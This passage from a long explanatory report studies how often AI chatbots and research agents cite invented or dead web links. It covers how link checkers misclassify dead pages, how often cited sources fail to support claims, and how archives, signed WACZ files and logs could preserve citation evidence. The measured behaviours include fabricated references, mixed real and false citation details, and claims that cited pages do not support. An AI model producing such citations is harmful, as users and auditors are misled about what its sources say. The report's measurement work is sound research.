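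| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.8% | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI deep research | 3.5% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 3.2% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0% |

At c = 16/26, the formula's estimate of invented links is slightly below zero for OpenAI's agent, so link rot and archive gaps alone could account for all of its failed links. For Gemini's agent, even the lowest estimate leaves many invented links.

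c may be high for pages that search engines find. Search engines and archives both discover pages by following links, so these pages are more likely than average to have a capture. The Wayback Machine had copies of about 95% of the dead pages linked from *New York Times* pages of 2013, although that sample favoured archived pages. But chatbots often cite deep pages and very recent ones, which archives tend to miss or reach late.

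The formula can't change the rate for GPT-4o, because none of its failed links had an archived capture. All four OpenAI search models share this pattern, and Rao and colleagues take it as a sign that these models invent every address that fails. But it is odd that none of the four models' roughly 109 failed links had a capture. Another team had collected the answers for a 2025 paper, so some of the cited pages had probably died by the time of the check, and an archive should have had copies of at least a few.

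One possible cause is the tracking tag that OpenAI's products have often added to links. If the lookups included the tag, real pages that had since gone dead would have looked invented. Anyone who repeats the study should remove such tags first.

For a reader with one suspicious link, the useful number is the chance that a link classed as invented really is one:

chance = (d − s/c) / (d − s)

For OpenAI's agent, this is about 79% if c is 0.9 and zero if c is 16/26. The label alone is a poor basis for accusing a system of making up a source.

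### Testing the method on pages that existed

The best available test of the method comes from a study designed for another purpose. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The records list the addresses that each search returned, so the researchers could tell which cited links came from search results and which the model had added itself. They then sorted the links much as Rao and colleagues had, but counted only 404 and 410 replies as dead.

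ChatGPT had taken 159,580 of its cited links from search results. Of these, 2,566 were dead with a capture and 3,190 were dead without one, so the method classed the 3,190 as hallucinated. Nearly all of those must be false alarms, because a search engine had returned every address. So 2,566 of the 5,756 real dead pages had a capture, or 45%, which is the lowest value of c in the table above.

Tagged addresses may also have lowered this share, in which case the archive holds more of the pages than the test found. Even so, 45% is a fair estimate of how the method performs in practice. More than half of the dead pages it examined looked invented although they were real.

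The links that ChatGPT added itself are more likely to include invented ones. Of these 8,930 links, 68 were dead with an archive capture and 87 were dead without one. If gaps in the archive were the only reason for missing captures, the proportions from the search results would predict about 85 without a capture. There was therefore almost no sign of invention by this method, even among links that could have been invented. Claude's own links were dead without a capture more often, at 3.1%, but that was only 8 of 259 links.

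### Newer systems

Amani and colleagues also sent the same 1,000 questions to models released between February and May 2026. One of GPT-5.3's 534 links was dead and had no archived capture. The same was true of 6 of Grok 4.3's 4,406 links, a far lower rate than Grok 3's in the Tow Center test, although that test was harder because it asked for the address of a particular article. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, at 121 of 6,790 links (1.8%), but all of its links came from search results, so the 121 almost certainly led to real pages that had died.

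Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with citations and then opened the cited pages. Among the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94.1% to 100% of each model's links worked, and GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159. Two open-weight models did much worse. For OSS-120B, 16.1% of links failed, and it produced a report with valid citations for only 40% of the questions. For Llama 4 Maverick, 19.2% of links failed, and it produced such a report for only 30% of the questions.

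These failure rates include pages that blocked the checker, so they aren't rates of invention. They are still mostly lower than those of the 2025 systems in Rao and colleagues' study. The improvement is probably partly real, since newer models cite mainly what their search tools return. It may also be partly due to timing, because Onweller and colleagues opened the pages in the same process that produced the reports, which left little time for pages to go dead.

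### The phantom citations that were real

A detector can report fabricated references where there are none. In January 2026, *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reported that 17.0% of 5,514 citations in survey papers about AI were "phantoms", which could not be matched to any existing work. None of the 939 phantoms was a fabricated reference, and a second version of the paper withdrew the finding in November.

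The first version had extracted references from PDF files, a process that often damages text. For the second, İlter read the reference lists from the papers' source files and traced what each phantom had been:

| What the 939 phantoms were | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Real works that an automatic search confirmed | 652 |
| Fragments of tables, captions and broken lines | 208 |
| Real works with faulty details, web pages or software, or references not checked | 42 |
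| References reviewed by hand, none of them fabricated | 37 |

Many of the errors arose because the PDF had no space after a DOI, so the program added the following words to the identifier and looked up an address that had never existed. This explains 116 of the 154 phantoms that İlter first classed as having invented identifiers. A program that extracts web addresses from AI answers can make the same mistake. Rao and colleagues used a text pattern to extract the DRBench links, and some of the answers were in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. A few of their "invented" links may therefore also be real addresses with extra characters attached.

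The corrected fabrication rate is about 0.14%, or 13 references across 50 papers. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first version had extracted no citations. İlter made the final judgements alone, most of them without an individual search, so a few could be wrong, but not enough to bring the rate near 17%.

When fabrication is this rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Among 10,000 references at İlter's corrected rate, a detector that caught every fabricated reference and wrongly flagged only 1% of the real ones would flag 14 fabricated references and about 100 real ones. Only about one flag in eight would be right. The same problem probably affects links from the newest chatbots, since few are invented and many more are dead.

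İlter's first version had also called its figure a lower bound, because some of the citations it couldn't classify were probably phantoms too. The second version treats the 17% as an upper bound and recommends that checking tools distinguish "not found" from "not checked". Otherwise, a real source can be suspected of being fabricated because a search service refused the query.

The fabricated references that İlter did find would be hard for a link checker to catch. Several combined real and false details, such as the name of an existing method with the wrong authors, title and conference. Two of these carried the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted, so the link would open. The checker should therefore also compare the title and authors on the page with those in the citation.

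### Correcting links before the answer appears

Rao and colleagues turned their method into a small program called urlhealth, which an AI model can use while it is still writing an answer. PyPI's *urlhealth* page describes its four verdicts:

| Reply from the server | Wayback Machine | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | Not consulted | Live |
| 404 | Has a capture | Dead, with the capture's address |
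| 404 | Has no capture | Likely hallucinated |
| Anything else, or no reply | Not consulted | Unknown |

The tool avoids some of the study's errors because it returns "unknown" when a server is busy or refuses the request. But it accepts any page that returns a 200, including soft 404s. It also returns "unknown" for a 410, although a 410 is good evidence that the page once existed.

In the experiment, three models answered 435 of the ExpertQA questions and could use urlhealth to check their links and replace them over several rounds. According to the study, the share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

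The study's detailed results list 0.6% of GPT-5.1's final links as dead and another 1.8% as likely hallucinated. The study counts both as failed links, so the final rate should be 2.4%, a sevenfold reduction rather than the reported 26-fold one. By the same count, the final rates are 0.7% for Gemini and 0.5% for Claude. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of each model's final links. If 11% of these were dead, as in the browser test, GPT-5.1's true rate would be between 4% and 5%.

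The 16.0% starting point may not be comparable either. In the main test, GPT-5.1's search tool returned about 46 addresses per question, while the final answers had 11. If the 16.0% covers every address the search returned, some of the improvement comes from the model choosing among them, which it would have done without urlhealth. The reductions are still large enough that urlhealth probably helped.

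The model also has to act on the result. In an earlier trial with GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still not live. The model called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 48 links classed as invented remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

The experiment measured whether links opened, not whether the new pages supported the same claims. A model that replaces every dead link with a live one can therefore score well while discarding good evidence. For example, it could replace the deleted flood report with the 2019 newspaper article, which still opens but gives the outdated figure of 400.

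Deleting every failed link removes more real evidence for some systems than for others. According to the corrected estimates, between about 73% and 100% of the failed links from OpenAI's deep research agent once led to real pages, so deleting them all would mostly remove real sources. Deletion would do little harm for a system that invented most of its failed links.

When urlhealth finds an archived copy, it returns the copy's address, so the model can check the text and keep the source. The "likely hallucinated" verdict can be wrong, because a real report that no archive copied gets the same label. If the address came from the model's search results, the model should treat the page as dead rather than invented.

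### Whether the source supports the claim

Working links are now much more common than accurate citations. Onweller and colleagues checked each cited claim against the text of the page. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the source supported between 39% and 77% of claims, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate. GPT-5.4 had almost no failed links, and 94% of its citations led to a page on the right subject, but the source supported only 48% of its claims.

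The method was strict in ways that probably lowered these scores. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had none, including some that may have been the tested model's own comments. A language model judged each claim and failed it if the source contradicted it, left it out or was unclear. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. The differences between models are therefore better evidence than the exact percentages.

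Support fell as the models searched more. The researchers varied how many tool calls (searches and other actions) a model could make for each report.

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share of working links stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when combining many sources. Longer reports may also contain more uncited sentences before each citation, which would lower the score under their rules even if the models made no more mistakes. Either way, a long list of working links is weak evidence that a report is accurate.

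*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which 50% to 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support. The same review cites van Dort and Heuss (2026), who found that whether a model cites a passage is separable from whether its statement came from that passage. A model may therefore state something it learned in training and link to a page on the same subject.

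A claim missing from the cited page may still have come from a real source. Amani and colleagues broke answers into single claims and compared them with every page the search had returned. The citation next to a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. Other pages cited in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims matched pages the search had found but the answer never cited. If the flood report doesn't contain a claim, the checker should look at the answer's other sources before deciding the model made it up.

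The problem persists in models from late 2026. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined how systems including OpenAI's Astra describe earlier papers when someone asks whether a research question is still open. The papers were real, but the systems often exaggerated how closely those papers matched the question. When six systems received the same set of papers, independent checks rejected 26 of their 38 claims that a paper was a near match. With only 38 claims, the true rate could be well above or below 68%.

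The systems did better when they checked their own claims, rejecting 21 of the 26 wrong ones and keeping 9 of the 12 correct ones. This check takes little enough compute to run on every citation, but it needs the text of the source, so it works best while the system still has that text.

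## Saving the evidence behind an answer

An AI system has the exact text it is citing while it writes an answer, but the user usually gets only a link. Anyone who checks the answer later has to work out from live pages and archives what the model probably read. Saving a short record with each citation avoids most of that work and lets people inspect the sources as they were when the system used them.

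### What to record for each citation

Suppose a chatbot said in June 2020 that 400 homes were at risk and linked to the council's flood report. A full record of that citation has six items.

| Item | In the flood report example | Doubt that it settles later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Address | The report's page, after any redirects and without tracking tags | Which document did the answer use? |
| Time of retrieval | 14 June 2020, 09:12 | Did the system read the page before or after the council revised it? |
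| Text shown to the model | The extract that the system passed to the model | Did the model get the report, or an error page? |
| Passage relied on | The sentence that gives 400 homes | Did the model misread its source? |
| Hash of the text | A code of 64 characters | Has anybody edited the saved text since? |
| Address of an independent capture | A Wayback Machine copy from the same day | Did the provider invent the record? |

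If the text came from a search index or a cache, the record needs both the time of the answer and the date the crawler collected the copy. With only the time of the answer, a reader could think the page still gave the figure as 400 homes in June 2020, when it may have done so only in March.

The saved text should be the extract the model received, not the whole page. If the system cut off a report after two pages and a warning about an estimate was on the third, a checker can see from the extract why the answer left the warning out. Saving the passage that supports the answer also makes checking quicker, because the checker can find that sentence in a capture instead of reading the whole report.

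If someone changed 400 to 650 in the saved text, its hash would change completely. This protects the record only if someone other than the provider holds the hash, because otherwise the provider could replace both the text and the hash. The provider could include the hash in the answer or have an outside timestamp service sign it.

The hashes of the extract and a capture won't match because the two files contain different code and layout. To compare them, the system should search the capture for the passage. If the passage is missing, the model may have read an old copy, and the system can still correct the answer before the user sees it.

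### Save Page Now and Perma.cc

Save Page Now is the Internet Archive's free service for capturing a page on request. A user enters an address on the Wayback Machine's site, the archive's crawler fetches the page with as many of its images and scripts as it can, and the site returns the address of the new capture. According to the Internet Archive's guide for programmers, a program can also use the service by logging in, sending a capture request and then checking its progress with a status request.

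The documentation of palewi.re's *savepagenow*, a small program that asks the Wayback Machine to save pages, gives a limit of three captures a minute without an account and six with one. At six a minute, saving the pages behind an answer with 40 citations takes about seven minutes. One account running all day could save 8,640 pages, enough for 216 such answers. That is plenty for a law firm but far too few for a popular chatbot, whose company would need an agreement with the archive or its own store of saved pages. Looking for recent captures first would reduce the number of new ones needed, but the Wayback Machine also limits searches, to 24 a minute according to the June 2026 entry in the *Release History* of Wayback, a separate program.

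Perma.cc does a similar job for courts and scholars. The Harvard Law School Library maintains it, and a group of libraries helps run it. A user enters a web address, and Perma.cc saves the page and returns a short link to put in a footnote. A reader who follows the link finds the saved copy, the date and a link to the original page. Perma.cc's *FAQ* explains that users can delete a link only within 24 hours of making it. After that, the link joins the libraries' permanent collection. Perma.cc has a contingency plan for the collection in case the service closes.

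Perma.cc is free for courts and universities. Under the prices in its *Accounts and Usage Plans*, everyone else pays between 20 cents and $1.50 a link, depending on how many they buy. Forty citations would cost $8 at the cheapest rate. The terms of service, as the University at Albany quotes them, require that the page be free to read and that a legal or scholarly work cite it, so most chatbot answers would probably not qualify.

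Site owners can ask Perma.cc not to display copies of their pages, and the libraries then keep those copies private. Since Perma.cc's *New Perma policy regarding no archive metatags* (2018), a general "no archive" tag on a page no longer makes the record private automatically, but an instruction aimed at Perma.cc still does. Only the account that made a private record, its organisation and its library can open it.

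### WARC and WACZ files

Web archives store their captures in WARC files. A WARC file contains a crawler's requests and the server's replies, including the headers, for a page and its images, style sheets and scripts. Reading one usually requires special software on a server.

Webrecorder, an open-source project, introduced the WACZ format in 2021 to make web archive files easier to share. According to the Library of Congress' *Web Archive Collection Zipped*, a WACZ file is a ZIP file that holds WARC files, an index, a list of pages and a manifest with a hash for every file. A free tool opens it in an ordinary browser, so people can email a capture and view it without relying on any archive to stay online. The Wayback Machine can email users a WACZ copy of a page it saves.

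Saving cited pages takes little storage. Aturban, Klein and colleagues downloaded archived pages about 648,000 times for *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, and the downloads filled 1.46 terabytes, or a little over 2 megabytes each. At that rate, forty citations would take about 90 megabytes with images and scripts, and far less as plain text.

The maker of a WACZ file can also sign it. Kreymer, Cushman and Summers, in *WACZ Signing and Verification*, set out the steps:

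1. The software hashes every file and lists the hashes in the manifest.
2. It then hashes the manifest, so a change to any file would show up in this one code.
3. A server signs the code with the key behind its website's security certificate, which ties the signature to a domain such as a library's.
4. An independent timestamp service signs the signature. The file fails the check if its stated creation time is more than ten minutes from the timestamp.

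A digital signature on a saved web page shows which organisation vouched for the copy and when. It doesn't prove what the website sent, because a secure web connection leaves no signed record that a third party could check later. An AI company that signs its own copies therefore proves only that it hasn't changed them since signing. A library's signature is stronger evidence because the library has no interest in defending the AI's answer.

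Webrecorder's *An update on the WACZ format* (2023) describes an Associated Press article that embedded a signed copy of a tweet, so readers could check it even if the author deleted or edited the original.

### Robust Links, persistent identifiers and private logs

A Robust Link is an ordinary web link whose code also carries the original address, the date of the citation and the address of a capture. If the page dies, the reader can open the capture. If the archive has gone too, the reader can use the original address and date to search other archives. Klein and Van de Sompel proposed this kind of "link decoration" in 2015. A Robust Link doesn't store the page itself, so it helps only if somebody has made a capture.

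For a journal article, the record should include the DOI. For a preprint, it should also include the version number, because authors can revise a preprint without changing its identifier.

A provider's private log may be the only place that holds the exact text the model read. It can include pages that public archives can't reach, such as paywalled pages the provider has paid to access. But readers have to trust the provider not to edit or delete the log. Some logs also expire quickly. Google's monitoring logs for one of its developer products keep a response for 30 days by default.

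| Method | Who can inspect the copy | Who could alter or hide it | Paywalls and copyright | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save Page Now | Anyone | The Internet Archive, sometimes at the site owner's request | Saves only what a visitor without a subscription sees | Free, but slow |
| Perma.cc | Anyone, unless the record is private | Perma.cc, sometimes at the site owner's request | Accepts only pages that are free to read | Free for courts and universities, otherwise $0.20 to $1.50 a link |
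| Signed WACZ file | Anyone who receives the file | Its maker, but only before signing | Can hold any page its maker can open, but sharing it may infringe copyright | About 2 megabytes of storage a page |
| Robust Link | Anyone | Whoever edits the page that contains the link | Stores no copy | Free |
| DOI | Anyone with access to the article | The publisher | The reader may need a subscription | Free to cite |
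| Provider's log | The provider, and any court or regulator that can demand it | The provider | Can keep text without publishing it | Storage |

A public capture lets outsiders check the source, and a private log preserves pages that archives can't save. A system that keeps both and includes the hash of the log entry in its answer can resolve most later doubts about its evidence.

### How well these methods have worked

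According to the Internet Archive, two bots, InternetArchiveBot and WaybackMedic, have repaired more than 30 million links on Wikipedia and other wikis. InternetArchiveBot finds dead links in articles, looks for an archived copy and adds its address to the citation. WaybackMedic also corrects faulty archive links.

This works largely because the captures exist before the pages disappear. The Internet Archive follows Wikipedia's feed of edits, so its crawler can visit a page soon after an editor cites it. Many Wikipedia citations also record the date the editor read the page, which lets a bot choose a capture from around that time. An AI system could help its readers in the same way by printing the retrieval date next to each link. The 30 million figure counts links but doesn't show how often the capture contains the passage the editor used.

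Perma.cc has spread widely among lawyers. By September 2018, more than 350 institutions had joined as registrars, which manage accounts for their own users, according to Perma.cc's *Now you can pay for unlimited Perma links* (2018). The 20th edition of *The Bluebook*, the main American guide to legal citation, encourages writers to archive internet sources and names Perma.cc as one reliable tool. Neither fact shows how many citations the service has saved.

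No widely used chatbot appears to make a public capture of each page it cites. Of the citation formats described earlier, the one used by Anthropic's web fetch tool comes closest to the six-item record. It can return the page's text, the cited passage and a retrieval time, but the developer has to save them. The urlhealth tool looks for existing captures of dead links but doesn't create new ones, so it can't help with a page that nobody archived before the link died.

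### When an archive moves

A capture can become hard to find if its address changes. In *Where Did the Web Archive Go?*, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2021) followed 16,627 captures in 17 public archives for 14 months from November 2017. Four archives changed their addresses without leaving redirects or any other notice that a program could follow, so the researchers had to find the captures again by hand.

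| Archive | Captures in the sample | No identical copy afterwards | What happened to the old addresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Library and Archives Canada | 351 | 49 | All led to one general page about the new archive |
| National Library of Ireland | 979 | 192 | The collection moved twice, and a spam site took over one of the old domains |
| Public Record Office of Northern Ireland | 469 | 114 | All returned a 404 error |
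| Perma.cc | 182 | 182 | Perma.cc withdrew its long addresses and kept the short ones |
| Total | 1,981 | 537 | |

The figure of 537 overstates how much text disappeared, because the researchers counted a capture as missing if its date, status code or original address differed at all, and many dates differed by only a few seconds. Only 20 captures had no version they could find. The 1,981 is more relevant to an ordinary reader, who would follow an old link, get an error or the wrong page, and probably give up. Perma.cc is an exception, because the links it kept were the short ones that authors put in footnotes.

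Most of this was avoidable, because the Canadian and Northern Irish archives still controlled their old domains and could have redirected every address with a simple server rule. Canada's new archive later went offline, in April 2020, and was still unavailable when the study appeared.

Aturban and colleagues could find most of the captures because many archives include the original address and the capture date in the capture's address. They replaced the old domain with the new one and kept the rest. A short Perma.cc link contains neither the original address nor the date, so a footnote with only that link would be useless if Perma.cc closed. *The Bluebook* tells writers to add the archive link to the full citation, which avoids this problem, and an AI system should do the same.

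### Why replayed pages rarely give a stable hash

Fixity is evidence that a stored copy has not changed since it was made. Its importance became clear in 2018, when the American television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had tampered with her old blog posts or the Wayback Machine's copies of them. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. The Archive would have had a stronger case if an independent service could have confirmed that the captures had never changed.

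Comparing hashes taken at different times is an unreliable way to check that a web capture hasn't changed, because the same capture often gives a different hash when it is downloaded again. Aturban, Klein and colleagues downloaded 16,627 captures 39 times each. Only 11.55% gave the same hash every time, and 16% gave a different hash on every download. For about 40%, the hash had already changed by the second download, within two days of the first.

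These were not signs of tampering. The researchers had left out the archives' banners and rewritten links, but other things kept changing:

- A script on one page chose its header picture at random from three.
- Opening a capture sometimes prompted the Internet Archive to fetch a missing image from the live web, so the next visitor saw a fuller page.
- Archives supply each image from the capture closest in date to the page, and the closest one can change as the collection grows.
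- A service that protects one archive from spam altered the email addresses in its pages on each visit.
- Some images arrived incomplete, or not at all, because of temporary faults.

With this much ordinary change, an outsider can't tell tampering from maintenance. Aturban and colleagues conclude that hashes work on stored files, such as WARCs and WACZs, but not on pages that an archive rebuilds for each visitor. The Internet Archive doesn't let the public download its WARC files, so the best way to get a file worth hashing is to request the WACZ copy when making the capture.

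### Captures that somebody altered

An archive's operator can change what a capture shows. To demonstrate this, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017) set up their own archive and saved a NASA page on carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The capture showed a level of 406.31 parts per million in August 2017 and 270.31 in October.

A site's owner may be able to change what an archived page shows. In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) used websites they controlled to test eight archives. In seven, including the Wayback Machine and Perma.cc, they could change what a capture displayed after it was saved. The owner has to prepare the page in advance with a script that survives archiving. When a reader opens the capture, the script replaces the archived text, although the stored file stays the same. The method failed on Archive.today because that archive removes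 scripts from the pages it saves.

The researchers notified all eight archives in April 2025, and Perma.cc had released fixes by the time the paper appeared. They also found that site owners could recognise the archives' crawlers and send them a different page from the one ordinary visitors get. The text in a provider's log could reveal this substitution, but no later check of the archive could. Screenshots, which Perma.cc stores with its captures, also help against scripts that rewrite a capture.

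In February 2026, the operator of the web archive archive.today appears to have altered some of its captures. Editors of the English Wikipedia were already discussing whether to stop using the site, because its pages had been making visitors' computers send attack traffic to a small blog. According to *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026), evidence emerged on 18 February that the operator had replaced one of their own aliases in some captures with the name of the blog's owner. Two days later, the editors agreed to remove almost 700,000 links to the site.

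heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* and an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Wikipedia Blacklists Archive.today, Starts Removing 695,000 Archive Links* give the same account. They all rely on the Wikipedia editors' findings, so they are not three independent confirmations. The evidence is still good, because one editor saved copies of the altered pages and posted the links for others to inspect.

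The extent of the alterations is less certain. In the comments on Mitchsavl's article, one editor objected that the discussion had closed about seven hours after the report of tampering and that a single personal dispute proved little about the other captures. Mitchsavl replied that the operator had a history of malicious practices, citing an unapproved bot that had once added links to the site across Wikipedia. Nobody has shown widespread tampering, but outsiders have no easy way to rule it out. Archive.today supplies only a rewritten version of each page, and the code in that version refers to the site by different domain names at different times, so the hash of a capture can change even when nobody has edited it.

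Archive.today had resisted outside tampering better than any other archive in Kirchner and colleagues' tests, but that gave no protection against its own operator. It makes sense to save important sources in two archives with different owners. Wikipedia editors' main objection to dropping archive.today was that many sources had no copy anywhere else.

### Forty citations after three years

Suppose an AI system writes a report with 40 citations, all correct at the time, and an auditor checks them three years later. The number the auditor can confirm depends on what the system saved. The calculation uses these assumptions:

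| Assumption | Rate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages dead after three years | 25% | Pew's pages from 2020 and 2021, with 27% and 22% gone by 2023 |
| Live pages that have lost the cited information | 10% | *New York Times* links, from 4% when new to 25% after ten years |
| Dead pages with a Wayback Machine capture | 60% | The Internet Archive's check, with copies of 16 in every 26 dead pages |
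| Captures of dead pages that contain the cited passage | 80% | A guess |
| Changed pages with a capture from before the change | 40% | A guess |
| Pages that the system can capture when it answers | 85% | Zhang's test, in which 12% of pages refused even a real browser, with some allowance for paywalls |

Of the 40 pages, 10 are dead. Of the 30 live pages, 3 have lost the cited information and 27 still have it.

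With bare links, the auditor can confirm only those 27.

If the auditor also searches the Wayback Machine, they will find captures of 6 of the 10 dead pages, and about 5 of those captures will contain the passage (10 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.8). About 1 of the 3 changed pages will have an early enough capture (3 × 0.4 = 1.2). The total rises to 33.

Suppose the system tried to capture each of the 40 pages when it answered, and 34 attempts succeeded. About 4 of the other 6 pages are still live and unchanged (6 × 27/40), so the auditor can confirm about 38 pages in total.

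| | Bare links | Links and existing captures | Capture at answer time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed from a capture | 0 | 6 | 34 |
| Confirmed from the live page | 27 | 27 | 4 |
| Not confirmed | 13 | 7 | 2 |

The result for captures at answer time depends little on how fast pages die and more on how many sites allow the capture. If 40% of the pages were dead instead of 25%, the totals would be about 22, 30 and 37. If only 70% of sites allowed the capture, the auditor could confirm 36 citations from the system's captures, about as many as by searching the Wayback Machine if it held 95% of the dead pages.

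Of the unconfirmed citations under the bare-link policy, the 3 changed pages may do more harm than the 10 dead ones. The changed pages open normally but don't support the answer, so the auditor may record 3 errors that the model never made. Captures from the day of the answer would prevent most of these false errors and let the auditor identify any real mistakes.

The 85% figure holds only if the system checks each capture for the cited passage. Without that check, some of the 34 captures would be login forms or error pages. A private log of the extracts could help with the last 2 citations if the auditor trusts the provider.

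### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has detailed record-keeping rules, but they apply only to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. They do not cover most chatbots that answer general questions.

*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act with the July 2026 changes, contains three relevant duties. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that the provider can trace risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 18 requires them to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but that documentation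 describes the system, not its individual answers.

None of these articles mentions cited web pages. A provider could argue that logging a page's address and the time is enough, while a regulator could reply that tracing a wrong decision requires the text it was based on. The Act comes closest to protecting such evidence in its rule for certain biometric systems, which identify people from features such as their faces. Their logs must at least record which database the system searched and the input that produced a match.

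These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as certain medical devices.

Even then, a provider that considered six months suitable could delete its logs well before the three-year audit in the example. A customer who needs the evidence for longer should put the retention period and the right to export the saved text and hashes in the contract, or make their own captures.
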